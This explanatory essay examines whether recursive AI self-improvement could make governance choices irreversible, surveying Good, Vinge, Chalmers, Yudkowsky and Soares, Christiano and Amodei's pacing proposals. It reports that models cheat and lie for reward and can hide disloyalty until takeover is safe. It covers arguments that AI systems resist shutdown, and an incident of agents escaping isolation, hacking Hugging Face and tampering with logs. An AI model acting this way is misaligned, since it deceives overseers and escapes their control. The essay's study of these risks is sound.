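# The singularity as an argument for AI risk: could rapid self-improvement make governance choices irreversible?

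## What the argument says and where it came from

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do the research that improves AI, and years of progress take months or less. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. The philosopher Toby Ord defines recursive self-improvement broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), including cases in which people still do nearly all the work and cases in which the gains soon stop. The AI developer Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, which is better called "full" recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, said that this stage had not yet arrived and was avoidable, but warned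 that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Laws, safety tests and treaties take months or years to make. If AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) in less time than that, the rules and mistakes in place at the start might become permanent. That depends on whether an intelligence explosion would happen, whether anyone could halt it once it had begun, and whether anyone could later reverse its results. These are separate questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the others.

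### From Turing to Vinge

In 1951, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control (reprinted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician Irving John Good described a mechanism in a talk at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Once a machine is good enough at design, he said, people can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. He thought that whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the matter, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

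Later writers quote the version from six years afterwards, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

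People who quote Good often omit that condition. The philosopher David Chalmers ends his quotation just before it in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), the paper that did most to bring the idea to academic philosophy. The omission changes the meaning, because Good said the machine would be the last invention we need to make only if it cooperated by telling us how to control it. Good's paper opens by asserting that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he was not arguing for delay. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build it within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his forecast but not against his inference that such a machine would lead to an intelligence explosion.

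People can lose control of a machine simply because it is too fast, even if it is stupid. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made this point in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published between Good's two papers. He observed that a car may already have hit the wall by the time its driver reacts. People may have the power to stop a machine but lack the information to know when to use it: "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His example was a bottle factory programmed to maximize output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

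In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985), an American researcher who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s, put numbers on the feedback loop. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. He reasoned that when artificial computer scientists equaled the human ones in capacity, the halving time should itself halve, to two years. Cheaper computing would then allow more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still.

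Chalmers credits this argument to Solomonoff and quotes a simpler version of it that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that the researchers are programs running on the computers in question. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so they fit their next two years of work into one calendar year, and the two years after that into six months. The total is

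2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, because each one uses up only half of the time that remains. After ten of them the machines run 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and the limit is about a day and a half away. The sum works only if a round can shrink without end. If some part of it, say the training of a new model, always took at least a month, the doublings would settle down to one a month and the infinity would vanish. Speed would still grow about 4,000-fold every year, which is hardly more comfortable for a legislature. (Yudkowsky later marked the 1996 article obsolete and gave up its argument from hardware trends.)

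Solomonoff's own model works through spending. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on artificial scientists. Both *c* and *x* start at 1. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *R* · *x*  and  d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* · *c*.

The community grows by the money spent times what the money buys, and the larger the community, the faster computing gets cheaper. Setting *A* to 0.1733 reproduces the old four-year halving for as long as *c* stays at 1. Together the two equations give

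d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

Growth now depends on the square of the community's size, and *c* becomes infinite at a definite date. If *R* is 1, meaning that one year's spending is enough to match the whole human community at starting prices, Solomonoff put that date 4.6 years away. With a tenth of that spending it was about 11 years away, and with a hundredth about 21.5.

He did not believe in the infinity, and wrote that when one turns up in science, it usually shows that the equations are breaking down nearby. But he did expect a scientific community at least 100 times as large within the 11 years, which troubled him. He asked readers to imagine relativity, the automobile, the aeroplane, fission, the fusion bomb and the computer all arriving in a single year. Earlier technologies had come slowly enough for society to adjust, yet society had often used them badly.

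Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name and its bleakest form. His essay for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 and that the human era would end shortly after. He thought this intelligence could come from AI, computer networks, links between brains and machines, or improvements to human biology. He was much more pessimistic than Good about control, and thought an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

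Vinge argued that the obvious safeguards would fail. A confined machine that thought a million times faster than its captors would have years, by its own clock, to devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than rivals without them, and competition would favour the rivals. A legal ban would only ensure that someone else built such a machine first. These arguments are thought experiments and a guess about incentives, and the guess leaves out the possibility that rivals might agree to hold back. He thought people could still influence the outcome before the singularity, when they have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He compared this to starting an avalanche with a small push, and admitted that the right push may not be clear.

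### What "singularity" means

Vinge's word has since acquired many uses, and Sandberg (2009) lists nine of them in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. In the mathematical sense, a singularity is a point in a model at which some quantity becomes infinite in finite time, like the end of the four-year series. Sandberg found few people, if any, who considered infinite progress plausible, and Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject expects it. Both treat the infinity as a sign that the model must stop fitting at some earlier date, when something it leaves out must take over. Growth can also be super-exponential, with a percentage rate that keeps rising, without ever reaching a singularity.

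Sandberg and Yudkowsky associate Vinge with another meaning, a limit on prediction. Vinge described a point at which "our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), illustrated this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer: anyone who could predict its moves would have to play at its level, and anyone who could predict what a superhuman mind would do would have to be as intelligent as that mind. This meaning is hard to reconcile with the worry about governance, because if nobody can know anything about the world after the event, nobody can know that today's choices will still be binding then.

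The remaining sense is Good's loop, the intelligence explosion, which Chalmers takes to be the core meaning of "singularity". It requires only that AI improve AI fast enough, not an infinity or a completely unpredictable future. Yudkowsky complained that people conflate these ideas even though their strong forms conflict. For instance, an intelligence explosion would break the smooth trends that Ray Kurzweil and others use to forecast when new technologies will arrive. Ord uses "singularity" only for the mathematical point, and the governance argument is clearer under that usage because it can be made without the word.

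*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion: software, chip technology and chip production. A software intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms, data and methods alone, while the stock of compute (the hardware developers use to train, run and experiment on AI) stayed roughly fixed. The other two types would also require AI to improve chips, or both chips and the factories that make them. Building a factory takes far longer than training a model, so a software intelligence explosion would leave institutions the least time to respond.

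### The argument in five steps

As an argument about governance, the idea runs as follows:

1. AI becomes able to do AI research.
2. Each round of improvement speeds up the next.
3. The process outruns the institutions that might respond to it.
4. What emerges can block any attempt at reversal.
5. So the choices that people made beforehand bind everyone afterwards.

The first two steps of the argument come from Good, the claim about speed comes from Wiener and Solomonoff, and the rest comes from Vinge. Any one step can be wrong even if the others are right.

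AI might take over the coding and the experiments but never learn to choose which problems are worth pursuing. People would then still have to make those choices, and their pace would limit progress. Vinge described such a world, in which nobody automates the hardest design work, hardware stops improving, and a golden age turns out to be the end of progress. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. The company added that progress would compound even if that gap never closed, because each researcher could direct far more work. A failure at this step may therefore slow self-improvement without defeating the argument.

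Even if AI does all of the research, the second step fails if new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, because each round then takes longer than the one before. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that existing self-improvement loops do tend to flatten out. In one method, Self-Refine, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and the gains stop after a few rounds. However, most of these loops adjust a system's prompts, its stored skills or the code around it. Their plateau is weak evidence about what would happen if AI built a successor from scratch, with new experiments and a full training run.

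Whether self-improvement outruns institutions depends on how fast each moves. Chalmers requires only that superintelligence follow human-level AI within decades, which would leave time for several rounds of legislation. Even Solomonoff's 11 years would be long enough to pass a law. Institutions can also act in advance. Ord lists monthly limits on capability growth and enforced pauses at set capability levels, which would reduce the need to react quickly.

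Good's condition of docility bears on the fourth step. A system might be far better than any human at research and still accept correction or shutdown. The danger is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Ord points out that a single misaligned system inside the loop could deliberately corrupt every system after it. Even an obedient superintelligence could still make choices irreversible, because whoever commanded it could use it to stop everyone else from changing course.

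A permanent outcome might not reflect anyone's earlier choice. If it depended on an accident of training, the rules that governments wrote beforehand would not have affected it. Alternatively, those with the power to block all later changes might choose not to use it, leaving later generations free to decide again.

### What "irreversible" can mean

A process may be impossible to halt. Wiener's fast machine is an example, and so would be a self-improving system that had copied itself to computers its developers could not reach. This is alarming but does not determine the outcome, because such a process may still level off by itself and leave something people can repair.

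The result of a process may be impossible to undo, even if people could have stopped the process at any time before it finished. Extinction, which Vinge named as one possibility, is the clearest example. A regime whose AI systems detect and defeat every challenge would be almost impossible to remove.

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) that there might be ways to turn back, but people might be collectively unwilling to use them. Cheap superintelligence, he argued, would offer advances that are hard, and some would say immoral, to give up. His second possibility was that a superintelligence would outwit its makers. He noted the sceptics' reply that claims said to be true of superintelligence "by definition" may be circular.

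The need for coordination also makes it harder to reverse course. Scientific American reported in 2026 that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's concession that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. An economy that had come to depend on AI could be unable to turn back even if no superintelligence resisted and every off switch still worked.

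These three kinds of irreversibility call for different remedies. If a process could run out of control, people need to have a way to stop it ready before it starts. If a step would have a permanent result, they need to be cautious before taking it. If a change could be reversed but doing so would be too disruptive, they need agreements and fallback systems that make reversal less disruptive.

### Four positions

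Some argue that humanity gets only one attempt, because a misaligned superintelligence would never allow a second. Others accept that recursive self-improvement may be close but think developers and governments can supervise it and slow it by pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without halting development. Sceptics answer that no intelligence explosion will happen, or that people will be able to correct their errors along the way, as they have with other technologies. A fourth group argues that choices can become permanent even at ordinary speeds of AI progress, through lock-in, where a regime or a set of values becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time.

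## The view that humanity gets only one attempt

If humanity gets only one attempt, people must secure control over AI before it starts to improve itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the case for this view to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Three of its critics, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), call it the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. The book builds on premises that others worked out earlier, the first being that superintelligence will arrive.

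### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
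4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". He takes "before long" to mean within centuries, so his argument is much more about whether superintelligence will arrive than about how fast.

He gives two reasons for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 the forecasters of the AI Futures Project expected AI that could take over AI research to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed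 down.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Programming and machine learning qualify, because programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. Human reproduction does not qualify, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain does not qualify either, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original, although many fast copies working together might find an extendible method.

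The third premise is Good's feedback loop written as a proof by induction. If the first AI+ surpasses its designers by a certain ratio, then by Good's reasoning it can build a successor that surpasses the first AI+ by at least the same ratio, and enough of these steps lead to AI++.

The induction holds only if increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. Chalmers considered this thesis the most promising place to attack the argument, and Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* attacks it there. Chalmers defended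 the thesis by arguing that small differences in human ability already make large differences to what people design. Turing, for example, designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. This is thin evidence, because Turing also built on decades of other people's mathematics.

A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create more intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational. People may not want to build such systems, or may use legal, financial or military means to prevent others from doing so, and an AI+ may decline to create a successor. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he was not sure that prevention could last indefinitely. When he discussed this at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and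 staff agreed that their government would not try to prevent AI+, because, as Vinge had argued, a foreign power might then build it first.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Nothing in the argument so far shows that superintelligence would be dangerous. Chalmers notes that people care about an intelligence explosion because they care about particular abilities, such as doing science, making peace or taking over the world. He adds that it is a substantive question which of these would grow along with the ability to design AI. The one-attempt view depends on the ability to take over the world being one that would.

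In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The holder could be a government or company with an obedient AI, or an AI acting for itself. The holder might choose not to use the advantage. The United States, for example, was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom thought an AI would be less likely to hold back, because it might lack the doubts and internal disagreements that restrain human governments.

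He connected the danger to speed. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, the leading project would probably finish before the next one started, whereas over decades several projects would advance together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) estimates that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. At an ordinary pace, a company six months behind lacks half a year of progress, but if the leader's AI systems do five years of research in that time, the gap grows to five years. Ord expects self-improvement to favour a winner-take-all outcome for this reason.

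It is much less clear how large a lead would be decisive. A government with nuclear weapons can threaten a rival whose software is years ahead of its own, and the rival would have to find a way around that threat.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that unless its designers took special care, a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Even without a fear of death, it would resist being turned off because it can't win games while it is off. By the same reasoning, it would try to stop its owners from reprogramming it to play draughts, because it would then win fewer games of chess.

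Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that a system is usually more likely to achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is, if it survives, keeps the goal, becomes more intelligent and gains resources. He added that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a system benevolent.

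This argument shows that a system would have a reason to resist correction, but other reasons could outweigh it. Omohundro described the drives as tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them. A system would have little reason to stop its operators from switching it off if its main goal was to follow their current wishes, or if its only goal was to finish a short task.

Developers do not yet know how to give a system such goals reliably. "We already have very little ability to understand and control what AIs are after," MIRI's Rob Bensinger told the Los Angeles Times in *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026). Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training language models on human feedback, described the difficulty in lectures in November 2026. Training rewards high scores, and models increasingly cheat and lie to get them, according to Christiano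 (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks that when OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in 2026, events unfolded almost as they would in a takeover attempt, although the agents had no ambition to take over and did not see humans as obstacles.

### The first critical try

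Engineers usually learn by building something, watching it fail, and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this stops working once AI becomes able to kill everyone or to resist all attempts to change it. Before that point, a misaligned system does limited damage and its developers can retrain it, but afterwards no one could correct a serious failure. Adler's review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes its central passage, which concludes that ideas for alignment "need to work after the gap, on the first try".

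*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, expands on this with an analogy. Suppose you are considering making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first test him as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so you have learned little about what he would do with an army. A weak AI is in the same position because it has no realistic chance of taking over, and its good behaviour does not show what it would do if it had one.

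Developers could try to trick an AI into believing that it can take over, and train it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI that is not intelligent enough to see through the trick, so the developers would have to assume that a more intelligent one will behave the same way. Developers could also inspect a system's internal workings and predict what it would do. That prediction depends on a theory of how the system's thinking will change as it becomes superintelligent, and nobody can test the theory in advance. Recursive self-improvement makes this harder, because the AI that becomes capable of taking over may be a successor whose internals differ from those the researchers studied. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the proposal to have several superintelligences police one another, because that arrangement would have to work the first time too.

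They accept that engineers with robust tools and a strong predictive theory sometimes succeed at a first attempt, as with space probes, but they do not think AI researchers have either.

Almost by definition, nobody can safely test what an AI will do when it can overpower everyone. That leaves open how likely it is that methods which worked before will fail at that point. A review in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, lists three questions the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

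### Laws with nobody to enforce them

Laws bind people because police, courts and armies can compel them to obey, and treaties work when states can punish one another for breaking them. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that superintelligent systems could overpower national security institutions. He adds that international security assumes that humans control the most dangerous weapons. If he is right on both points, an AI treaty could remain formally in force after a takeover, but no government would be able to enforce it.

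Christiano defines takeover in the same terms, as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

Humanity could lose control before anyone noticed a takeover. Mowshowitz distinguishes a visible takeover from the "point of no return", at which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice, and he expects people to gradually lose the ability to change it. So governments might still be passing laws, and companies obeying them, after that point. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, said in November 2026 that he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months.

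### The demand for an enforced halt

Holders of this view therefore want governments to stop the development of superintelligence while they still can. In Chalmers's terms, they want to create a motivational defeater. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress before anyone builds AI able to automate AI research. The halt would last until researchers can make superintelligence safe, which might take decades.

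The draft treaty limits training by the number of floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. These limits are low enough to prohibit a run like that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, since they get more capability out of the same computation, and inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Members could impose sanctions on states that refused to cooperate and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

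Its drafters concede that a halt would give up benefits from AI, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that political will is missing and that advances in AI could make it less effective.

Several politicians have proposed banning superintelligence. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that on 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced the world's first bill to prohibit it, with cross-party support. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* dates to 23 September. Slowing AI development would give alignment researchers more time, so Miotti goes too far in saying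 that it would do nothing about the threat of extinction. However, it would still leave the final step untested.

Yudkowsky and Soares distrust a licensing system, which might seem a more moderate answer, and they explain why with a story. Aliens offer Earth great wealth to make an interstellar delivery, but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists have just discovered Newtonian mechanics, which passes every test they can think of except for small anomalies such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. They ask a regulator for permission to launch. The regulator should refuse, because Newton's laws break down at the speeds involved, but probably couldn't tell that from the evidence.

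### Would gradual progress give warnings?

Many people resist this view because they expect AI to advance in small steps, in many places at once. The economist Robin Hanson argued for this in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson held that innovation consists mostly of small improvements that firms buy, sell and copy, so no single project should outgrow the rest of the world. He cited Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s built computer tools partly to build better tools, but never left its competitors behind. Yudkowsky compared AI to the first nuclear reactor, in which a tiny increase in the number of neutrons passed on by each fission made a dying reaction grow by itself.

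Christiano set out a different version in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, several times the normal rate. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, although almost everyone would find it astonishingly fast. The difference matters for governance because people would see powerful and sometimes faulty AI systems all around them before the dangerous ones arrived.

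Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, updated the objection in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the discussion beneath it. In his version of the story there are many generations of Bob. The first works as an intern, later ones manage teams, and one may be the mayor of a real town. For the book to be right, every Bob must hide his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds that very unlikely. He expects increasingly large failures, so that if humanity does end in disaster it will have "had many shots and missed them all". In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, the cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman similarly tells the podcaster Liron Shapira that bad things short of extinction will happen, and that people will then have a chance to stop. Shapira objects that nobody seems to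 have a way to shut down every company's systems.

Yudkowsky answered objections like Barak's: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." However many steps there are, an attempted takeover would fail at every one but the last. A system that plans to seize power only when it is sure to win has as much reason as a loyal one to behave well until then.

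Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a line of models would seize power once it safely could. If disloyal models hide this perfectly, twenty well-behaved generations leave the probability at 50 per cent, because loyal models would produce the same record. If each disloyal generation has a 10 per cent chance of giving itself away, twenty clean generations lower the probability to about 11 per cent. Barak's optimism therefore requires disloyal models to make detectable mistakes, which would have to be very rare for Yudkowsky's pessimism to hold.

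There are reasons to expect some mistakes. One participant in the discussion pointed out that an AI with only a 10 per cent chance of success might try anyway, because it expects stronger AIs to replace it. But the calculation treats each generation as an independent test. If developers train every model until the signs of disloyalty disappear, a clean record may mean only that the model has learned to conceal them. Christiano has the same fear about penalties for cheating.

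Barak disagrees with the book less than he first seems to. He accepts that AI systems deeply embedded in the world's infrastructure could cause human extinction if they all turned malicious at once, and that people might explain away the earlier failures. Another participant replied to Yudkowsky that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. The environment after the gap is different, but the differences may not matter to alignment. Nobody in the exchange produced evidence that would settle this.

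Christiano has since become much more alarmed. He now thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and puts it at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He has not adopted the view that disaster would come without warning. He said the past three to six months had brought roughly the events one might expect shortly before something very bad. These are the warnings that a gradual takeoff was expected to provide, and he worries that developers will carry on regardless. He wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence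 explosion, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own systems going wrong.

Hanson's point about many competitors has held up better than the idea of a lone project. For example, a Chinese company is only six months behind the Americans. With many competitors, one company is less likely to overrule the rest, but more companies have to agree before anyone can stop.

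### Which premises need an explosion

Yudkowsky complains that people keep mistaking his argument about the gap for one about sudden takeoffs or a single dominant AI. The book's history helps explain why. In her Asterisk review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier traces roughly the first two thirds of the book to a story that circulated on blogs between 2005 and 2008. In that story, an AI's values warp beyond recognition during a burst of self-improvement that the bloggers called "FOOM".

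Much of the argument works without a burst of rapid self-improvement. A system with long-term goals has a reason to avoid shutdown, however slowly people built it. The first-critical-try argument requires only that AI eventually become able to overpower humanity. Scher and colleagues treat automated AI research as one accelerating factor, and think that even without it, a few more years of progress like the last five could take AI well past human level. Chalmers's third premise does require machines that design better machines, but the process could take decades.

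A decisive strategic advantage for a single project depends much more on an explosion, because at ordinary speeds competitors have time to catch up. A large group of AI systems could still take over together without any one of them being far ahead. Speed also affects how much people can learn along the way. Ord points out that larger jumps in capability between releases would remove society's opportunity to learn from the harm that intermediate systems do. Without an explosion, developers would still face the last step that Yudkowsky and Soares consider untestable, but they would reach it later and after experience with many more of Barak's intermediate Bobs.

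## The view that self-improvement can be slowed and supervised

Many people who build the most capable AI systems think recursive self-improvement is close and dangerous but still controllable. In their view, the risk depends on how quickly one generation of models builds the next and how well people examine each model before relying on it. They want to slow this process enough for safety research and law to keep up, while continuing to build AI.

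### Three futures and a missing option

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described three possible futures in a June 2026 Anthropic essay. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because more training does not produce good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. They think this unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the work of developing AI while people still choose the directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more, but its slowest human step would limit its speed. Code review has already become such a bottleneck at Anthropic. The third future is full recursive self-improvement, in which the supply of compute and the efficiency of algorithms determine the pace and people mostly just check the results.

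Favaro and Clark think the second future is the likeliest. They are least certain about what would happen to alignment in the third. Models might find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop. Or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might compound as each generation builds the next, until people lose control. People might also lack the tools to tell which was happening, and constitutions would still limit how soon they could hold elections.

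They therefore want the world to have a verifiable option to slow or pause, and they expect Anthropic would use it if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such an agreement would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries have made similar agreements on nuclear missiles, but building the inspection systems and the trust took decades, and a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

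In July, more than 1,300 staff at AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. The AI Daily Brief lists the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI among the signatories. Another signatory, the policy writer Dean Ball, is quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* as saying that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Pacing in this sense would limit future acceleration and need not make AI progress slower than it is now.

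### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote on 12 September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI.

The other was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had roughly 1,200 agents working on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with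 a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thinks the calls in 2023 for a slowdown made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that today's models are still too weak to take over, and that nobody can learn from them what a model will do once it can. Amodei's case for a slower pace depends on today's failures resembling the ones that will matter later.

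His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, lasting access like that of an employee. They would check how the company trains its models as well as the finished models, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's own staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
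3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Financial Express reported in *We must slow the pace* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Mowshowitz is disappointed with what followed, writing in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

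Amodei wants both talks with China and restrictions on it. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he supports limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against model theft. A larger American lead gives American companies more time to spend on safety before a Chinese rival catches up. The same restrictions might also make China less willing to cooperate on the third step.

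### A speed limit on self-improvement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last of these.

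This is hard to reconcile with his own company's statement in June that it wanted an option to pause. The two are consistent if he means a pause by the United States alone, which is how Mowshowitz reads him. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would welcome a pause by everyone, and why he believes Anthropic can build the technology safely and would notice if it couldn't.

Amodei proposes five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams summarises in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine it, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Evaluators would work inside the companies. New models would have to wait before helping to build their successors, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds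 before advancing capabilities. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause.

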